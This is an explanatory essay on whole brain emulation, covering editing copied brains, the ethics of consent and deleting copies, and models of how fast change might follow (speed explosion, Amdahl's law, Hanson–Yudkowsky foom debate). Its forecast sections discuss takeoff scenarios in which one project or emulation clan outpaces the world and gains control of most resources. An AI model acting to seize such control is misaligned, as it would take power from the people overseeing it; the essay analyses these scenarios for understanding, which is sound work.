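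Bostrom and colleagues cite later reports that the mice were also more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. Operators who tested only an edited emulation's memory would miss a side effect like this. More than 25 years after the discovery, nobody has turned it into a treatment that makes healthy people learn better. This is partly because altering human genes is difficult and dangerous. Operators wouldn't have that problem, but they would still have to look for side effects they hadn't thought of.

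### Why had evolution not made the improvement already?

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives a reason to expect results like this. It proposes that, for any simple improvement to the human body or brain, we ask why people haven't already evolved to have it. For example, if a small genetic change makes mice learn faster without any drawback, natural selection has had plenty of time to find it. Unless the question has a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. The paper is about drugs and genes, but the question also applies to emulations, for which the three kinds of answer it accepts are sometimes easier to give.

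One is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and around 60% in newborns. Until modern medicine, a baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. These limits may explain why people don't have larger brains, and they don't apply to an emulation. It runs on electricity, which can supply far more energy than an animal could get from food, and memory chips are plentiful. A larger brain is therefore one of the more promising changes. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest giving up some of the cortex that handles smell or movement in exchange for better abstract reasoning, which might suit an emulation that does office work.

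Sleep is a less promising target. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that it has functions besides saving energy that people don't understand well. A faithful copy of the brain would presumably still depend on those functions, even though it wouldn't need sleep to save energy.

Another possible answer is that evolution couldn't have made the change. It couldn't grow a silicon chip to do arithmetic, for example. It also gets stuck when every small step makes things worse, even if a large step would help. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix, which people would often be better off without. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution may have been unable to shrink it away gradually. An operator can make several changes to a brain at once and avoid the harmful steps in between, but only if they know which combination of changes would help.

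Evolution is also slow. According to Bostrom and colleagues, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Many slight improvements may therefore remain to be found. However, slight improvements take the most runs to detect. If an improvement raised test scores by 0.1%, the 40,000 runs calculated earlier would take more than 3,000 years of subjective time for the edited version alone.

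The remaining answer is that evolution favoured survival and reproduction, while people want other things. Boredom and anxiety may have kept our ancestors alive, but an employer might want an emulation that never got bored. Sotala describes two methods, both suggested by Carl Shulman. The operators could edit out the effects of boredom and fatigue, or they could save a copy of the emulation while it was fresh and return to it whenever the working copy got tired. The second method requires no understanding of fatigue, but it erases whatever the tired copy had learned.

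Editing motives is risky even if the edit works as planned. Sotala describes an emulation that is upset because its friends are dying, so it gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. It then has no wish to repair the damage. An operator who judged the edit by how happy the emulation said it was would call it a success.

Critics, including Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, have objected that the evolutionary question assumes that nature's designs are nearly perfect. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their method looks for the places where evolution falls short. If it overestimates evolution, they say, people will worry too much about a change, and a change that still passes deserves more confidence. That is a fair reply about safety, but a method that raises too many false alarms could also make operators abandon good edits, and knowing that an edit passes doesn't tell them which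 neurons to change.

The method offers little guidance if nobody can explain why a trait evolved. In that case, Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution unless there is other evidence, such as experiments on a closely similar system. A second copy of the emulation is about as similar as a system can be, so careful trials on copies could overcome the evolutionary objection, as long as running them is acceptable.

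### Consent and suffering

Most edits to a working brain would probably be harmful or useless. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Shulman's prediction that experiments with simulated drugs, surgery and genetic changes would probably leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. If operators tested 1,000 edits for 30 days each, the copies would experience a total of 82 years. Running the copies faster would shorten the operators' wait but not that total.

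Whether this would matter morally depends on whether emulations can have experiences. Kent says that no firm facts about consciousness settle the question, and that a copy could in principle behave like a person without being conscious. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as writing that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail". He thinks people should avoid hurting emulated animals that might be able to suffer.

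By that standard, the emulated mice that researchers would use to prepare for a human emulation need protection too. The case for protecting the first edited human emulations is stronger, because they could say that they were suffering. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about Sandberg's work, also raises the question of what it would mean to "kill" one version of an emulation while others keep running. Sotala's method requires deleting failed copies, and each deletion would raise that question.

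The person who agreed to the scan can't easily settle these matters in advance. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, say that nobody could give volunteers a complete list of the risks, because nobody knows how others will use the results. They recommend a long training period to give volunteers time to withdraw. They also worry about a donor who regrets the decision but can't have the emulation switched off, because by then ethical rules protect it as a separate individual. They think the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for medical research on people, would arguably also cover research on the emulation.

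If so, the operators would need the emulation's own consent, and copies might answer differently once their lives had diverged. An edit could also change the answer, since an emulation that operators had made more agreeable might accept further edits that the original person would have refused. Operators could ask an unedited copy instead, but it would be consenting to a risk that a different copy would take.

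The paper *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulated minds depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. Institutions work at human speed. If an ethics committee took two weeks to review each round of edits, ten rounds would take more than 20 weeks. At a speed-up of 100, the trials would take up only three and a half days of that.

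## How fast would things change after the first emulation?

Change after the first emulation would be rapid if many people, or many emulations, worked on improving it and each improvement was easy to find. Chace expresses this as a fraction, in which progress equals the effort people put in divided by whatever slows them down. Bostrom sets out the same idea in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, gives his version as

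rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. If the effort doubles while the difficulty triples, progress slows to two-thirds of its previous rate.

Bostrom sorts the possible transitions from a human-level machine to one far beyond human ability by how long they take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. He models the rate of progress as a fraction, the effort put into improving the machine's intelligence divided by the difficulty of improving it. Nobody has agreed on units for intelligence or difficulty, so the fraction can't be used to determine which takeoff will happen, but it separates two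 possible causes of faster progress, more effort and less difficulty.

### Easier for a while, then harder

Bostrom expects progress to become much easier once the first human emulation works. Until then, its builders have to scan a brain and interpret the images, which might take an industrial plant with hundreds of scanning machines. Afterwards, improving the emulation is mostly a software problem. Programmers could speed up inefficient code and look for simpler models of neurons that work as well. The builders could also scan more people with different talents. Managers would have a lot to learn too, since nobody has ever employed a worker they could copy, reset and run at different speeds.

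Bostrom thinks the difficulty may then rise again. Programmers would fix the worst inefficiencies first. Extra scans would soon add little, because copies of one person can each learn a different trade, and scanning a single brain might even be enough. Emulations or their human supporters might also win laws against copying them or experimenting on them, but he thinks competition could just as easily push the law toward allowing both.

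Evidence from brain simulations supports the part of this forecast about speed. Redesigned software has made simulations 2 to 20 times faster, although better hardware contributed to the largest gain. Making an emulation think better is harder, because nobody knows which edits to try. Bostrom notes that a fast emulation could read a whole library but, with a human memory, would forget most of it, so it might need a new architecture before it benefited much from the reading.

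He expects hardware to be easier to improve. Once a project has proved itself, buying more computers might increase its computing power by several factors of ten, and custom chips might add another one or two factors of ten. But he notes that this depends on how much computing power the project uses at the start. Giving a program that runs on a PC a thousand times more computing power can cost a million dollars, while expanding one that fills a supercomputer would cost far more. The first emulation would probably fill a supercomputer. If it needed 20,000 H100s, the central estimate in the 2026 forum post on emulation and AI, a thousandfold expansion would take 20 million, which is half the world's stock of AI computing at the end of 2026, as forecast by the post's source.

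Commenters in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion object that a project would use up any cheap hardware on its way to human level, leaving no reserve to draw on afterward. This objection is weaker for emulation than for AI in general. A half-finished AI program is often useful, so its makers have a reason to give it more hardware, but a partial emulation may be useless, so its builders could leave a large reserve untouched until the whole emulation worked.

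### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The effort could also grow if emulated engineers design the chips they run on, because faster chips would let them design the next chips sooner. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He also quotes Yudkowsky's short 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of work.

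Suppose the first emulated engineers run at human speed. Their first doubling takes two wall-clock years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

In theory, infinitely many doublings of speed fit into four years. The tenth takes about a day and a half, after which the engineers are 1,024 times faster than people.

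In another version, Chalmers supposes that each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, intelligence has risen only 2.6-fold, so most of the growth is in speed. He accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed or intelligence, but thinks that both could still go far beyond human levels in a fairly short time. Yudkowsky's 1996 article is now labeled "obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work doesn't endorse the article's argument from hardware trends.

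The four years also assume a start at human speed. In general, the total is four years divided by the starting speed-up. Emulated engineers who started at ten times human speed would reach the limit in about five months. If they started at 1/65 of human speed, the best speed of Fudan's Digital Brain, they would need 260 years. Human engineers would be faster in that case. If they doubled chip speeds every two years, the emulations would reach human speed in about 12 years, and the feedback could start then.

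Solomonoff's own version adds researchers instead of speeding them up. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, measures three quantities: the size of the computer science community, including machines (*c*), the computing power that a dollar buys (*x*), and yearly spending on machine researchers (*R*). Both *c* and *x* start at 1, and

yearly increase in *c* = *R* × *x*

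yearly growth rate of *x* = *A* × *c*,

where *A* is set so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more machine researchers. With *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones, and the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With *R* = 0.1 it takes 11.1 years, and with *R* = 0.01 it takes 21.5. Spending a hundredth as much therefore delays infinity less than fivefold.

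Solomonoff took the infinity his equations produced as a sign that they had broken down, though the philosopher Thorstad lists him among the defenders of the singularity hypothesis. Solomonoff thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still considered hundredfold growth in 11 years very likely.

His version needs minds to be cheap, but no single mind has to run fast, so delays between processors wouldn't stop it. He expected 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, to cost $100 million by about 2025. Renting 20,000 H100s for each of 10,000 emulated engineers, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $3.5 trillion a year.

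### When each doubling takes more work

In his sum, Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The table shows what happens for engineers who start at human speed if each doubling takes more work than the last.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Wall-clock years for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
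| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | A doubling every 2 years |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Each doubling takes longer |

The sum stays finite as long as the work rises less than twofold with each doubling. According to figures in Sandberg's 2010 blog post, the number of people in computer science grew 20-fold during the billionfold growth in hardware, which is about 30 doublings. If the doublings came at a steady pace, each took about 10% more work than the last, which would stretch four years to about four and a half. Most computer scientists don't design chips, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that rising difficulty alone wouldn't have stopped the feedback.

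Computer chess is less encouraging. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that chess programs' ratings have risen linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Each equal gain in rating therefore required multiplying the inputs again. However, this depends on how you measure skill. Every 100 rating points multiply a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so those odds have grown exponentially.

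Faster chips may not speed up the emulation in proportion. The bandwidth of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. If that bandwidth set the emulation's speed, and emulated engineers achieved the same gain every two subjective years, the sum would be seven years.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guesses that if somebody had given Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, their next doubling would have taken about 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster. He writes *y* for the subjective time they have spent on research and assumes that computer speed grows as e^*y*. Their subjective time then passes at the rate

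d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

and it becomes infinite when wall-clock time *t* reaches some fixed date *C*. Even a long standstill would matter little. If progress in chips stopped for ten subjective years while the engineers ran at 64 times human speed, people outside would wait 57 days.

In this scenario, Yudkowsky supposes that the chips' customers and investors are emulations as well as the engineers, and that robot hands and sensors get faster along with them. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it only to show what strong feedback looks like. In the comments, someone who appears to be Hanson calls the model "extremely stark" because it omits the usual parts of even the simplest economic growth models.

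In Bostrom's example, people outside the system double its ability every 18 months. Once the system contributes as much to its own improvement as they do, its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and it becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months. The example assumes that improvements keep getting easier as the system gets better. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offers such equations only as illustrations and says real growth would slow near physical limits.

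A pure speed explosion would look dramatic only from outside. *Can intelligence explode* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion and compares what participants and human observers might experience. If a whole society sped up together, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, its members might notice only the planets moving more slowly across the sky.

### The work that stays slow

Only part of the work would speed up, because each chip design still has to be manufactured, and an advanced chip typically spends around three months in the factory. If the whole cycle takes two years, infinitely fast engineers could shorten it only to those three months, so they could make progress at most eight times faster.

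This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fixed share of the work can't go any faster,

overall gain = 1 ÷ (fixed share + (1 − fixed share) ÷ speed-up).

The table gives the gain for engineers at different speeds. The last column returns to the four-year sum and gives the time for ten doublings if each would take two years at human speed.

| Fixed share of the work | Gain at a speed-up of 10 | Gain at 100 | Gain at 1,000 | Greatest possible gain | Time for ten doublings |
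|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit | 4.0 years |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 4.2 years |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 | 12 years |

If 10% of the work can't be sped up, the work as a whole can go at most ten times faster. Each doubling would then take at least about two and a half months, so speed would never become infinite. But a doubling every two and a half months would still be very fast. Amdahl's law rules out fast change only if the share that can't be sped up is large, and nobody knows how large it would be.

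Some of the slow steps take much longer than three months. Bostrom notes that building more chip factories normally takes several years. Physical experiments, such as growing cells or testing a new material, can also go only as fast as the physical processes involved.

Supplying enough power could also be slow. If each emulated engineer needed 7 megawatts to run at human speed, as estimated for Graphcore chips, 10,000 of them would use 70 gigawatts, about the output of 70 large reactors. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulation uses far more energy than a brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production when he wrote. He thinks energy costs are likely to matter most when hardware is the last requirement to be met.

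The fixed share could shrink as the engineers adapted. They could replace some experiments with simulations, run others in parallel, or choose designs that need fewer factory runs. But they would still have to do some of the replaced experiments to check that the simulations were accurate.

### Thinking alone

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, tests the value of fast thought with a device from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, people enter a sealed room where time runs 365 times faster than outside, so a year passes in one outside day, but nothing can enter or leave until the year is over.

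Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for a chamber in which a year passes during one day outside. A researcher inside whose laptop breaks, or who needs one missing document, may lose months. A small group can follow a bad idea all year because no outsider tells them to stop. A company could send in its programmers and get a year of new code the next day, but it would still have to test the code and deliver it to customers. The chamber would help most where a head start is worth a lot of money, as it might be for a hedge fund. Gwern concludes that a world with such chambers would look much like ours.

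An emulation would avoid many of these problems. It could use the internet, and while it waited for a page to load, it could work on something else or slow itself down. It could also copy itself. It wouldn't need a year's supply of food, and it wouldn't age, so it could earn 12 doctorates without using up the best decades of its life. Gwern thinks people who doubt the value of a faster mind are wrongly picturing it locked in the chamber.

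An emulation that switches to other tasks while it waits would get more done in total, so a fast mind would still be useful. But switching tasks wouldn't shorten the slow steps, and a year-long drug trial would still take a year. The emulation's advantage would therefore be greatest in mathematics and software, and smallest in work that depends on factories or patients.

### Five forecasts

Forecasts of what happens next differ partly because they assume different kinds of emulation.

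| Forecast | Starting speed and cost | Changes to the brain | If these assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed feedback | At least human speed, and faster on each new chip | None | Human engineers set the pace |
| Hanson's economy of copies | Cheaper than human workers, and usually much faster | Small adjustments | Emulations stay rare and growth hardly changes |
| Shulman's organisations of copies | Cheap enough to make many copies, at any useful speed | None, because the organisation can choose which copies to keep | Copies form small teams at most |
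| Yudkowsky's local explosion | Fast enough for quick experiments | Large improvements that lead to further ones | The leading project gets faster but not much smarter |
| Gradual growth | Slow and expensive | Slow to develop | Spare computers or easy improvements make change abrupt |

#### An economy of copied workers

Hanson expects an economy that can copy its workers to double about every month. Factories today can make more machines but not more skilled workers. If the computers they made could run emulated workers, the economy could increase its labour and its machines together, and each would help produce more of the other.

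He bases this partly on history. By his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump as large as those two would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, but they show that growth has sped up by large factors before. Neither earlier change happened within a few years.

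An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, the typical speed in Hanson's society, would experience 83 years between doublings of the economy. To the emulations, the economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

None of this requires improving the human mind, but it does require cheap emulations. Sandberg suggests that emulations would start to compete with human workers when running one cost about a million dollars. Renting the chips for one emulation at $40,000 an hour would use up a million dollars in 25 hours. The forum post compares this hourly rate with the $200 an hour that a senior office worker costs. An hour of the emulation's work would cost 200 times as much at human speed, and 40 times as much at five times human speed.

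If chips kept the same price while their arithmetic speed tripled every two years, a 200-fold reduction in cost would take almost 10 years. If memory bandwidth set the speed, the reduction would take more than 22 years. Hanson's boom would begin only after that reduction, unless builders found a much simpler model of the brain or computers had become far cheaper before the first emulation. Sandberg expects a dramatic economic shift if people can run many emulations from the start.

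Demand would also raise the price of computing. Bostrom points out that if a copy earned more than it cost to run, investors would bid up the price of hardware until the difference disappeared. Running more copies would then require more chips and power stations. For the economy to keep doubling every month, people or robots would have to double the number of both at the same pace, and nobody has built industrial equipment anywhere near that fast.

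#### Organisations made of one person

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers how copies of the same person might work together. The copies would diverge as they gained different experiences, but he argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

Suppose a company saves an emulation every morning, gives 100 copies different problems and keeps only the most successful one each evening. Each of the others loses one day of memories. A copy that regards the survivor as itself might accept this, though no human employee would. The company can then improve its workforce by selection, without knowing how to edit a brain. It could also spend less on recruitment and supervision, because it would know its workers unusually well.

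Copies that cooperate closely could achieve more than the same number working separately. Solomonoff observed that two scientists do about twice the work of one if they work separately, but far more if they communicate very well. He expected the parts of one large machine to share ideas in more detail than people can. Copies of a person would still have to talk or write to each other unless somebody altered them, so they would gain less from cooperating than his machine would.

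Superorganisms need a lot of hardware. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, 1% of the computing power forecast for the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations, and all of it could run 2,000. Twenty copies could make a good research team, but there would be little of the competition between groups that drives the evolution Shulman describes.

#### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether growth would happen mainly inside one project. The book that collects their debate includes Hanson's chapter *Emulations Go Foom* and Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. "Foom" is slang for sudden, explosive growth.

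Hanson thinks that useful improvements usually come from many firms, which trade with and imitate each other, so even very fast growth would spread through the economy. Yudkowsky thinks that a mind able to redesign itself could use each improvement to find the next, and could outpace the rest of the world. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he predicts that someone would try to make emulations more intelligent, and that the emulations would then keep improving themselves.

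Their disagreement about emulations therefore depends on how easily operators can improve a copied brain. Nobody currently knows how to do this, which favours Hanson. A project that could only add chips would compete with anyone else who could buy them. Keeping the scan secret might protect its lead for a while, although a rival who stole access to a 3-petabyte emulation could copy it in about four weeks over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

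Bostrom argues that if a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects could develop at the same time. A project that spent ten years making its emulation affordable would give its rivals plenty of time to catch up.

The 2011 mailing-list post *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* predicts this more gradual change. Its author expects people to get more brainpower from emulations mainly by running more copies or running them faster, because making them more intelligent would take a long time. A single emulation would then be unlikely to gain control of most resources. The author allows that a large clan of copies might behave like one agent, but considers that a gentler change because the clan would be human in origin.

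That forecast best fits the costs of 2026. It would be less convincing if the first emulation arrived decades later, when there was a huge reserve of cheap computers. If there was already other AI instead, the emulation might contribute very little to further change.

### If AI already does the research

AI systems already do some research work under human direction. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, helped write the 2026 forum post and produced the rough cost estimates in its appendices. The post's ideas are human, according to its author.

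This is evidence that AI can help with research, but not that improvements in AI now sustain themselves. Researchers could check for that by applying Yudkowsky's test for Intel's engineers, which would mean taking away the AI tools, keeping the money, chips and staff the same, and measuring how much progress slowed. It would be even better to check whether each new generation of tools shortened the time to the next.

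We can't answer this from progress in 2026 without such a comparison, because other inputs are growing too. The forecast behind the forum post's figures predicts that the world's AI computing power will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. AI could improve faster just because companies have more than twice as much computing power.

An emulation would be an expensive addition to a laboratory full of AI researchers. By the forum post's estimate, a language model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour. A few thousand dollars of AI work on the emulation's software might speed up research more than the emulation would.

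However, AI could make the emulation much cheaper. The forum post discusses training a neural network to imitate it, a method called distillation. Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities is about a thousand times lower than the post's estimate for a detailed emulation. A thousandfold saving would cut the price of an hour's thought from $40,000 to $40, less than the office worker costs. But according to the post, distillation would probably work best for a few seconds of behaviour. Copying how a person changes over months might require running the original emulation for months to produce the training data, and the result might no longer be faithful enough to count as the same person.

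Gwern suggests that if specialised programs keep getting faster, the people directing them will eventually account for nearly all the time a task takes, giving companies a reason to replace those people with fast, general minds. An emulation could do that job, but so could any other AI with the same abilities, probably at a lower cost.

An emulated person might still be useful where people want human judgement. Suppose a safety committee takes two weeks to review each new AI system. A committee of emulations running at five times human speed could do the same reading and discussion in less than three days, though the law would have to recognise its decisions. The forum post expresses doubt that this would add much legitimacy, because living people with AI assistants could also review systems faster than they do now. These people would be cheaper to employ and would not need brain scans.
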